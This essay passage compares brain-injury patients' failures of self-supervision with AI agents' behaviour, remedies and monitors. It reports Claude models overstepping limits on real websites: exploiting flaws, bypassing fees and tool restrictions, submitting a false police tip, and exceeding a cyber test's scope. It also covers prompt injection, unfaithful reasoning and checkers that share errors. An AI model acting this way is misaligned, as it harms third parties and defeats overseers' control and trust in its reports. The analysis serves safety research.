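The comparison with patients is weaker than it looks. Patients still reach for the jug even though their brains keep changing, so an inability to learn on the spot cannot explain their behavior. A model's response to its text can also change while its parameters stay fixed, because a line stating that the task is over can alter how the model treats everything above it.

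The prediction about tools would also hold if agents were just too persistent, since more tools give an agent more ways around an obstacle. Shallice's method of leaving objects on the desk suggests a better test. Researchers could give an agent extra tools that are useless for its task and count how often it uses them, especially after it has finished.

### Coupons, pop-ups and planted instructions

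*Caution for the Environment* (2024) describes a similar experiment. It tested ten models as agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and choosing what to click. A typical request was to report the day's financial news. The simulated screens also contained irrelevant material, such as coupons, in pop-ups, search results, recommendations and chats. Although nobody in the experiment was trying to trick the agents, this material misled both general models and models specialised for this kind of work.

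Giving the agents a better view of the screen was not enough to solve the problem, so the fault seems to lie at least partly in how they select actions. F.K., the patient with carbon monoxide poisoning, had a similar problem, because information he did not need still steered his attention.

*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) cites findings that agents resist distraction better when they receive an accessibility tree, a structured text description of the elements on a page, along with the screenshot. It also notes that many pop-ups close by themselves once the agent uses the main page. An agent can ignore these pop-ups and lose nothing, so a test should count unnecessary clicks separately from failed tasks.

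Neither count would be enough to diagnose utilization behaviour. Healthy people toy with objects and click on pop-ups too, so an agent's rate means little without a human comparison. Some clicks may also be sensible, since a user who asks an agent to buy shoes might want a coupon, and an agent may click on a pop-up to close it.

Prompt injection is a different problem, in which somebody hides a command in a web page, email or file, hoping that an agent will read it and obey. In 2024 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues built a test called AgentDojo, in which agents did office work, banking and travel booking with tools that could return such text. The attacks succeeded against the best agents in under 25 per cent of cases, and in 8 per cent when a separate detector screened the text. Those agents are long out of date, and both attackers and developers have changed their methods, so the figures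 don't show current rates.

An agent that obeys a planted command resembles the patient who took being handed objects as a request to use them. The agent has misjudged whose wishes count, which fits the social explanation of utilization behaviour better than the idea that patients cannot resist the objects. Unlike a jug, however, a planted command comes from an attacker who wants it obeyed and can rewrite it until it works.

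### What agents did on real websites

The clearest recent evidence about agents outside simulated settings comes from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). It describes actions Claude models took on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In some cases a model exploited a software flaw or submitted a sensitive form. In others it bypassed a restriction to reach data, or evaded the limits on its page-fetching tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

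Most of this behaviour looks like pursuit of a task rather than capture by objects. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic classes most of it as "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts one case in which a model helping with a researcher's statistics project queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. The model found a way to get data it needed for its task, whereas a patient who pours water because he sees a jug would not be expected to pick a lock to reach one.

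The case behind Bot Mutiny's headline most closely resembles utilization behaviour. Anthropic was using Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model filled in the form as if it were a possible witness, left the name and contact fields blank, and submitted it. The police website marked the tip as spam.

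Here the page did determine the action, and on a page with a currency converter the model would presumably have converted some currency. But Anthropic had told it to find something to do on each page, which makes the case more like Lhermitte's procedure, where the examiner hands over the objects, than like Shallice's. The instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not sending forms. The model may therefore have followed its instructions exactly without recognizing, as any adult would, that nobody should send the police an invented lead as an exercise.

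Fortune also mentions a model that submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. People make similar slips when they continue a familiar routine past the point where they meant to stop, and filling in a form normally ends with submitting it. The model may equally have understood submission to be part of the task. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher would need to know what instructions the model had about submission and whether it could still state them.

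Earlier incidents in cybersecurity tests look even more like excessive pursuit of a goal. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's safeguards for general-release models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The task called for hacking, so this rate does not show how often such incidents happen in ordinary use.

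A model in such a test might believe that everything it touches is part of the simulation. In an assessment of other incidents, published in September, Anthropic tested this explanation by editing a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions, so a mistaken belief about the setting cannot be the whole explanation.

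That result resembles goal neglect in that the model could state a reason to stop and did not act on it. But Duncan's volunteers had no motive for ignoring the plus sign, whereas the model had a task to finish and may have given it more weight than the harm. Anthropic also found that the models never tried to hide what they had done, and that they kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, although in some cases they attempted to stop. An agent whose behavior was driven by whatever it came across would have been more likely to abandon the exercises.

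### Three things called confabulation

An agent's account of such an episode may be wrong. People often call an AI system's false account a confabulation, and they use the word for at least three things: false facts, false memories of what the system did, and false reasons for doing it.

When a model invents a court case or a book, most people call it a hallucination. The parallel with clinical confabulation is weak, because patients who confabulate mostly make mistakes about their own lives, and most of them admit ignorance when there is nothing to remember.

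An agent's false reports of its past actions resemble confabulation more closely, at least on the surface. An agent might report that it had tested some code when it had not. If the record of its actions is still in the text it can read, it has the information to report them correctly, just as HW had the facts to correct himself. If software has replaced the record with a short summary, the agent has to reconstruct what it did. Since programmers usually test code after changing it, the agent may report that usual sequence as what happened. Many confabulating patients similarly mistake something they did habitually for a specific event. But the patient has lost access to memories through injury, while the agent's developers can keep a complete log and check the report against it.

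A false first-person statement may not be a false memory. In its tip to the police, Haiku wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description", although the page gave no description of the killer. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic believes the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. If so, the tip was closer to fiction than to confabulation, and the error was sending it.

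Models that give false reasons have the best clinical parallel. Gazzaniga knew the real cause of P.S.'s choice, so he could tell that the reason P.S. gave was wrong. Researchers who can see or change what happens inside a model can check its stated reasons in the same way.

### Reasons that do not match the cause

In 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude in which it had strengthened the internal pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, so that the model brought nearly every reply back to the bridge. Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* describes a user asking this model for an apple pie recipe that left the bridge out. The model gave a few steps, then wrote that the bridge would come into view after 30 minutes of baking. It broke off with "Whoops, let me start over", then said there was no valid way to picture making an apple pie without the bridge, because the two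 did not go together.

The model detected the unwanted bridge but could not keep it out, which resembles an anarchic hand. Its explanation is more like P.S.'s, because the real cause was a change engineers had made to its internal activity, and nothing in the conversation revealed that change. This is one anecdote about an old model, and the reply may have been partly playful, but the cause is not in doubt.

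In a better-known case, nobody had tampered with the model. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One route through the model estimated the rough size of the answer, another worked out the exact last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. Lindsey (2026) cites this kind of failure in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* as evidence that models can misdescribe the mechanisms they use to calculate.

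The model was trained on many explanations of addition, but presumably none that described its own method. The shoppers who praised the quality of identical stockings were in a similar position, since quality is the usual reason for preferring a pair. But a question about how someone did a sum can also be a request to show how such sums are done, and the schoolbook method would be a good answer to that request.

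These explanations came after the event, so P.S.'s story about the shed could not have caused his pointing. Reasoning models write their steps before the answer, so those steps could be its real cause. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether written reasoning reveals what influenced an answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, 39 per cent.

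A person who lists two of their three reasons has not said anything false, so leaving out an influence is not yet confabulation. Some of the models' reasoning came much closer, arguing at length for the wrong answer on other grounds. The models are old, and multiple-choice questions may show written reasoning at its least faithful, because a model that can answer without writing anything does not depend on what it writes. On problems too long to solve without written steps, at least some of those steps must contribute to the answer. Gurnee and colleagues saw a sign of this in Claude's mathematics after they removed its J-space.

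### Planting a thought

To learn whether a model can ever report its internal states correctly, a researcher needs to know what the right answer is. Lindsey arranged this by planting the state himself. He recorded Claude's internal activity, *h*, just before it responded to "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average activity for the same request about other words. The difference, *v*, is a pattern that stands for bread. He then added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation:

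new *h* = *h* + *s* × *v*

Here *s* is the strength of the injection, and a value of 2 or 4 worked best. The prompt explained that a researcher could inject thoughts and would do so on half the trials, and that the model should report whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, named the concept correctly and stayed coherent. The order matters because a model that has already started talking about bread could infer from its own text that something was wrong.

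Lindsey tested nine of Anthropic's released models, of which Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best. The table gives results for Opus 4.1.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Concept planted at the best layer and strength | Detected and named on about 20% of trials |
| Nothing planted | Reported a thought on 0 of 100 trials |
| Random pattern planted, at about four times the strength | Reported a thought on 9 of 100 trials |
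| Concept planted, with permission to discuss any concept if none was detected | Detected on 18% of 50 trials |
| Concept planted, with only the question "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" | Possible signs of detection on 2 of 50 trials |

The 20 per cent is interesting because there were no false alarms in the 100 empty trials, whereas a model that guessed or played along would have reported thoughts on those too. Zero in 100 is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent. The planted patterns did not increase the model's rate of yes answers to unrelated questions, which suggests that they had not made it more likely to answer yes to anything. The offer to discuss any concept dealt with the possibility that the model claimed to detect a thought only so that it could talk about the planted word.

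However, some model versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals, with less emphasis on honesty and harmlessness, often reported thoughts when there were none. Models that had not yet been trained to act as assistants also had fairly high false alarm rates and did no better than chance overall. The ability therefore seems to depend on later training as well as on the basic design.

Most trials failed. In one, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean" and the model responded, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had affected the model's wording but not its report about itself. At high strengths, the injected concept took over the response. With "vegetables," for example, the model wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

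The two error rates make a report of a planted concept much more informative than a denial. Suppose a model is given 100 trials, half with a planted concept, and every failure is a denial. The model reports 10 of the 50 planted concepts and denies the other 40, along with all 50 empty trials. Since 40 of its 90 denials are wrong, a denial only lowers the chance that a concept was planted from 50 to 44 per cent. Anyone who relied on such a model to report interference with its workings would miss most of it.

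Even a correct report may include invented details. Opus 4.1 described one planted concept as feeling "overly intense", but the experiment cannot show whether that was true. When Lindsey planted patterns with no known meaning, the model sometimes named words such as "mirror" or "Pennsylvania", which he suspects it made up. It may have correctly detected that something was there but misidentified it. A follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), uses almost the same prompt and scores detecting a thought separately from naming it.

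Lindsey told Transformer that models had developed the ability without being trained for it, but that there was no clear trend across models. Opus 4 and 4.1 date from 2025, and newer models may have different success rates. Planting a pattern in a model is also unnatural, so the results do not show how well it can report the ordinary causes of its behaviour, such as a hint in the question.

In *Missing the Subject*, the philosopher Daria Zakharova doubts that such abilities could amount to introspection. She argues that a language model has no lasting subject whose states it could report, and that its self-reports rest on public text, which could equally support a judgement about another system. She also objects that self-monitoring is too common to count as introspection, since many systems that regulate themselves clearly do not introspect.

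Lindsey's experiment is hard to reconcile with the claim about public text, because the planted concept appeared nowhere in the conversation. Her point about self-monitoring is stronger. Lindsey wanted evidence that the model represents the fact that it has a thought, in addition to having the thought, and he accepts that he has not shown this directly. But supervision depends on monitoring, and a report that reliably tracked a model's internal state would be useful whether or not there was a subject behind it.

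### A word the model did not choose

Lindsey's last test of self-report resembles the experiments on choice blindness. He showed Claude a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and filled in Claude's answer himself, using a word such as "bread" after an unrelated sentence. When he then asked whether Claude had meant to say the word, it usually answered that the word was an accident. Johansson and Hall's volunteers, by contrast, failed to notice most of the swapped photographs.

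The model could have reached this verdict by rereading the sentence and judging that "bread" did not fit. To test this, Lindsey planted the pattern for "bread" in the model's activity while it read the original sentence, before the word appeared. The model then tended to accept the word as intended. Planting the same pattern after the word appeared did not have this effect. The model was therefore relying at least partly on a trace of what it had been about to say.

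The comparator model gives roughly this explanation of why people feel they made a movement. In that model, a movement feels alien when it lacks a matching prediction. Lindsey produced the reverse error by supplying a matching prediction for a word the language model had not chosen. Such a monitor can catch an output that does not fit the intention, but it fails when something has altered the record of the intention.

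Once the model had accepted a word, it invented an explanation of why the word had come to mind. In one example the explanation was plausible, and the model stood by it. For "bread", the explanation was so odd that the model withdrew it. HW also agreed that his story about his children sounded strange, but he kept believing it.

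## What restores supervision in patients and in AI systems

Most remedies for failed supervision do part of the supervisor's work from outside, without changing the supervisor itself. A sound can interrupt a patient who has spent too long on one task, a therapist can point out errors, and a carer can clear distracting objects from the table. Training is more ambitious because it aims to enable patients to do this work alone. Researchers have tried versions of these remedies on AI systems, but the evidence from patients and the evidence from AI systems rarely match closely.

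### Interruptions and reminders

Shallice and Burgess's patients did badly on the Six Elements test largely because they stayed too long on one task. Tom Manly and colleagues tried interrupting people with this problem in *Rehabilitation of executive function* (2002). Ten patients with brain injuries took the Hotel test, which gave them 15 minutes to do some of each of five tasks. Finishing all five would have taken over an hour. In one condition, occasional tones cued the patients to think about their overall goal but gave no information about the tasks.

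Without the tones, the patients did worse than healthy people of the same age and IQ, often because they carried on with one task and neglected the others. With the tones, they improved significantly, and on important measures they no longer differed significantly from the healthy group. Ten patients are too few to show that the gap had closed, but the same patients did better with the tones than without them on the same kind of task, a comparison that Shallice and Burgess's study lacked.

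A tone cannot remind someone of a rule they have forgotten, so the patients must have known the rules and been able to switch tasks. They seem to have lacked a cue to compare what they were doing with what they meant to do.

Gracey, Fish and colleagues tested the idea in daily life with 74 people in *A randomized controlled trial of Assisted Intention Monitoring*. One group had two training sessions, then received eight "STOP" texts (short for "stop, think, organise, plan") at random times each working day. The other group learned about brain injury, played Tetris and received eight texts a day that they were told to ignore. After three weeks, the second group switched to the training and the "STOP" texts, while the first group's texts ended.

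Among people who completed the trial, those receiving the texts carried out 3.7 percentage points more of their daily intentions (95 per cent confidence interval 0.1 to 7.4). But when Gracey and colleagues compared all participants by their original group assignment after the first three weeks, the difference was 1 point (−9 to 11). This comparison is fairer because a fifth of the participants dropped out, but it was too imprecise to detect a modest benefit. The clearest gain, of 7 points, was in making phone calls at set times, which an answerphone recorded. Participants reported their own success with their other intentions.

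The benefit appeared only while the texts were being sent, and scores on executive tests taken without them did not improve. The texts therefore seem to have compensated for the deficit without repairing it. A Norwegian trial listed in MedPath's *Goal Management Training (GMT) for Improvement of Cognitive Control Function After Acquired Brain Injury* includes a separate cueing group, which may show how much alerts add to training.

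A reminder serves a different purpose in a language model, because the model's instructions usually remain in its context. In 2025 Philippe Laban and colleagues gave models the same request either all at once or in pieces over several turns. Performance was on average 39 per cent lower with the request in pieces. Repeating the earlier instructions at every turn recovered only part of the loss, perhaps because the models' own mistaken early answers were still in the context.

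Those reminders repeated the instructions, whereas Manly's tones had no content. The word "Wait" is closer to the tones, because it greatly reduced models' failure to correct their own errors without hinting at where the error is. Neither result comes from an agent doing a long job with tools. A direct counterpart of the Hotel test would give an agent five tasks and too little time, interrupt it at random times with a signal that mentions none of them, and count how many tasks it neglects.

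### Training people to stop and check

Goal management training teaches people to interrupt what they are doing, recall their main goal, divide it into steps and check their progress. The current version takes about 20 hours and includes mindfulness exercises and homework. *Effectiveness of goal management training in improving executive functions* (Stamenova and Levine, 2018) combined results from 19 groups in which about 300 people received the training. More than half had an acquired brain injury, such as a stroke or a blow to the head, and the rest included healthy older adults and people with addictions.

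The table gives the average effects as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the benefit of the training divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Outcome | Straight after training | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Standard executive tests | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Everyday executive tasks | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Patients' ratings of their own executive problems | 0.14 | 0.13 (not significant) |
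| Ratings by relatives or therapists | 0.34 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Daily living | 0.66 | 0.39 |

The everyday tasks include versions of the Six Elements and Multiple Errands tests. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.30 would put the average trained person above about 62 per cent of the untrained group. The apparent growth on standard tests from 0.23 to 0.55 may not be real, since only six of the 17 groups with these tests had a follow-up.

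The figure for daily living is among the least certain, though it looks the most encouraging. It comes from seven groups whose results varied enormously, and only three had a follow-up. Several of its measures were ratings of how well people met their goals or resumed their roles. Six of the 19 groups had no untrained comparison group, although leaving these out generally made the effects larger. One of the two reviewers, Brian Levine, helped develop the training.

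Groups with more hours of goal management training tended to improve more, and differences in hours accounted for 44 per cent of the variation between studies in results on standard executive tests. An earlier review of 12 studies, *Goal Management Training for rehabilitation of executive functions*, found that the training worked better when combined with other methods, but Stamenova and Levine found no significant difference between the training alone and combined programmes.

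Later results also suggest that gains are hard to keep. *Comparing the CO-OP Approach to Usual Occupational Therapy for Adults with Executive Dysfunction* (2025) describes a trial of a similar strategy, "goal, plan, do, check", in 87 adults whose injuries were on average more than five years old. Each participant chose everyday goals, and therapists worked on only three of them. People who learned the strategy reported more improvement than those who had ordinary occupational therapy, even on the other goals, which suggests that the strategy carried over to new activities. However, the advantage had disappeared by the follow-up. Among children with brain injuries, *Cognitive rehabilitation in paediatric acquired brain injury* found no difference after two years between those who had goal management training and those who had only learned about the brain.

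*A Systematic review and meta-analysis on prospective memory rehabilitation* (Soda, Bartucca and colleagues, 2026) covers treatments for difficulty remembering to do things at the right time. Ten randomised trials showed a moderate average benefit, though there were signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Most evidence that the benefits carried over to daily life came from questionnaires, which are unreliable when patients are unaware of their difficulties.

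After this kind of training, a patient still has to think of using the strategy at the right moment, which they often cannot do. *Long-term compensatory treatment of organizational deficits in a patient with bilateral frontal lobe damage* identifies starting the strategy as the remaining problem and cites the case for portable devices that remind patients to use it.

Developers can train a habit of checking into a language model's parameters. In 2024 Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems and then revise its answers, without telling it whether the first answers were right. Revising lowered its accuracy by about 11 percentage points. They then trained the model with a method that rewarded it for improving on its first answer, after which revising raised its accuracy by about 4 points. Training it on examples of successful corrections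 had worked less well. The tests covered only mathematics and programming, on a model that is now old, so they don't show whether a trained habit of checking carries over to other kinds of work. The clinical trials leave the same question open.

### Showing patients their errors

Telling people who confabulate that they are wrong seldom helps. HW, for example, explained away his 32-year-old child. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* describes a treatment that leaves less room for such explanations. In each session, Mónica Triviño and colleagues gave patients 12 things to remember, such as words, news stories or photographs from their own lives. The patients recalled them immediately and again ten minutes later. After each attempt, the therapist went through every error and showed the original material again. She also told patients to attend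 more closely and to think before answering, because saying nothing was better than guessing.

Triviño and colleagues gave ten patients nine sessions over three weeks while ten others waited. All 20 had been confabulating for at least three months. The researchers measured the effect with new material and no feedback.

| Average number of responses | Treated, before | Treated, after | Waiting, before | Waiting, after |
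|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |

After treatment, the patients gave nearly twice as many correct answers as before and failed to answer slightly less often, so they had not simply learned to keep quiet. Five people from the waiting group then had the treatment, and their confabulations fell to an average of 11. Relatives and therapists reported that all ten patients in the first treated group had acted on false memories before treatment, and that only one still did so afterwards, occasionally.

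These are large effects for nine sessions, but the trial was not randomised. Triviño and colleagues assigned patients first by order of arrival and later by where they lived, and the therapist knew who was in which group. The waiting patients had no comparable sessions, so some of the benefit could have come from the extra attention. Only five patients had a later test, too few to show how long the improvement lasts.

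Triviño and colleagues thought three weeks was too short to rebuild a process that injury had destroyed, so they inferred that the patients could still check their memories but were not doing so. On their account, a healthy person searching for a memory often finds several candidates that fit about equally well, and the competition prompts a careful check. In these patients, one candidate wins so early that no competition registers and no check begins. A conflict monitor has the same weakness when the correct response is barely active.

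The results fit this account but do not establish it. The therapist told patients to study the material more carefully and to be more cautious when answering, so the treatment may have improved what they stored, how they searched or how they checked. The patients' memory remained poor in general, so a broad recovery of memory is unlikely. They also made fewer false identifications on a recognition test, but either better learning or better checking could explain that. Half the patients had also had strokes in the right hemisphere, so many may not have had the orbitofrontal fault that Schnider describes.

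Whichever step improved, the therapist had proof, which most families lack. Triviño and colleagues note that confronting patients unsystematically can make confabulation worse. A failed software test or a broken rule can give an AI system the same kind of proof. The best evidence on this comes from systems with a separate checker.

### A planner with its own monitor

Language models used to fail at planning in a way that resembled goal neglect. A model would propose walking between two rooms with no connecting door, although it could identify the move as impossible when asked about it separately. *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2024) introduced the Modular Agentic Planner to address this problem. Each of its six modules was a copy of GPT-4 with its own instructions and, in most tasks, two or three examples.

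The task decomposer module sets an intermediate goal, and the actor module proposes moves towards it. The monitor checks each proposal against the rules. If a proposal breaks a rule, the monitor sends the actor an explanation and requests another move. A predictor generates the position that a legal move would produce, and an evaluator estimates how many moves would then remain. The planner usually compares two moves at each point and searches two steps ahead before choosing. The orchestrator checks whether the goal has been reached. Mondal and colleagues compare the monitor to the anterior cingulate cortex, the predictor and evaluator to the orbitofrontal cortex, and the decomposer and orchestrator to the front of the prefrontal cortex.

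One of their tasks was the Tower of Hanoi, an older puzzle similar to the Tower of London. The solver moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They disguised it as a puzzle about moving numbers between lists so that GPT-4 could not rely on solutions in its training data. The table gives the percentage of problems solved without an illegal move.

| Task | GPT-4 alone | Best of the other methods | Modular planner |
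|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, three disks | 11 | 46 | 74 |
| Tower of Hanoi, four disks | 2 | 5 | 24 |
| Four-step route between rooms | 20 | 50 | 95 |
| Route after the rewards have moved | 31 | 54 | 48 |
| Delivering goods by truck and plane | 7 | 17 | 24 |
| Stacking blocks, with misleading names for everything | 0.2 | 10.6 | 27.4 |

The other methods included showing GPT-4 worked examples, having it write out its reasoning, and having several copies debate. Since the debating copies all had the same job, the planner's advantage over them suggests that dividing the roles helped. When Mondal and colleagues built the planner from a smaller model, Llama 3 70B, it solved half of the three-disk problems, slightly more than GPT-4 did with worked examples.

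They then removed one part at a time, as in a lesion study. Without the monitor, the planner solved 27 per cent of the three-disk problems instead of 74, and 31 per cent of its moves were illegal, about the same share as for GPT-4 alone. Without the look-ahead search, it solved 32 per cent but made no illegal moves. The monitor therefore kept the planner within the rules, while the search helped it reach the goal. Removing the monitor also removed the explanations it gave the actor, so the experiment cannot show whether blocking illegal moves would have been enough.

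In one run, the complete planner failed on six problems and revisited an earlier position in five of them. The monitor made no mistakes in that run. It checked whether moves followed the rules, and the rules allow returning to an earlier position. The patient who put the dropped matches back in the box had a similarly narrow check on his actions.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models plan far better without such help, so the size of these gains is a poor guide to what a monitor would add now. The difference between the effects of the two removals is more likely to hold for newer models, because it concerns what each part does.

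### When the checker fails too

In 2025 Mert Cemri and colleagues examined records of failed tasks from several popular systems in which language models work together. They sorted the failures into 14 kinds. A little over a fifth of the failures came from missing, incomplete or mistaken checks, or from stopping too early. The rest came from how people had designed the system and specified its task, or from poor coordination between the agents, such as one agent ignoring what another had said. A better final check might have caught some of these other failures, but it would not have removed their causes.

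Some of the systems already had a checker. In one, a team of agents wrote a chess program that passed review but accepted illegal moves, because the reviewer checked whether the code would compile but not whether it followed the rules of chess. The monitor in the modular planner had an easier task because it judged one move at a time against a few explicit rules.

The checker was the same model as the actor whose moves it checked, so sharing a model does not always ruin a check. Separate instructions and a fresh view of the problem may have helped, as a new conversation did for the code reviewers that Khullar and colleagues tested. But when the difficulty lies in the problem itself, the model may make the same mistake in a new conversation.

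In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues measured how often this happens across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture tended to make more similar errors. The most accurate models also made similar errors, even when they came from different developers, so using a checker from another company gives less protection than it seems to.

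An example with partly invented numbers shows how shared errors weaken a checker. Suppose a worker gets 100 questions wrong, each with three wrong options, and a checker flags any answer that differs from its own. If the checker's errors are unrelated to the worker's, it might get 10 of these questions wrong and choose the worker's option on about 3, so it would catch 97 errors. If the same questions are hard for both, it might get 50 wrong and choose the worker's option on 60 per cent of those, so it would miss 30 errors. A checker that runs the code or looks up the record avoids much of this problem, because its verdict no longer depends only on what it would have answered itself.

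### Taking the object away

Removing a trigger requires no supervisor. If a patient pours water whenever he sees a jug, a carer can put the jug in a cupboard. None of the trials above tested this for utilization behaviour, so the case for it rests mainly on the behaviour's apparent cause. The nearest experimental evidence comes from the woman with corticobasal degeneration who grasped a cup with the wrong hand less often when the cup was upside down.

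In the earlier example of the patient with the comb, taking the comb away leaves no competitor to the schema for answering the examiner. But that schema's trigger strength is still only 0.4, below the 0.5 it needs to run, so the patient stops combing his hair and still does not answer. Removing the object prevents the wrong action, but someone may also have to prompt the right one.

The patient does not have to remember to use this remedy. The reviews that Soda and colleagues summarise recommend both mental strategies and external aids for people with mild memory problems after brain injury, but external aids tied directly to particular activities for people with severe problems.

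Developers can limit what an agent can act on by giving it fewer tools and less text. In 2025 Tiantian Gan and Qiyao Sun used a search program to select the tools relevant to each request and showed the model only those. The model then chose the right tool 43 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent when it had the whole list. The experiment tested only tool choice for requested tasks, so it does not show whether agents with fewer tools also take fewer unrequested actions. Dividing instructions among agents may help for a similar reason, since Bhandari and Duncan's volunteers neglected a rule less often when the extra rules belonged to a different part of the task.

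How well such limits work depends on whether the agent is distracted or is trying too hard to finish its task. The Claude model that filled in the police form could not have sent a false tip without a way to submit forms, regardless of how it understood its instructions. But the model that queried a state agency's database without paying had already bypassed one barrier, and if it had lost a single tool, it might simply have used another.
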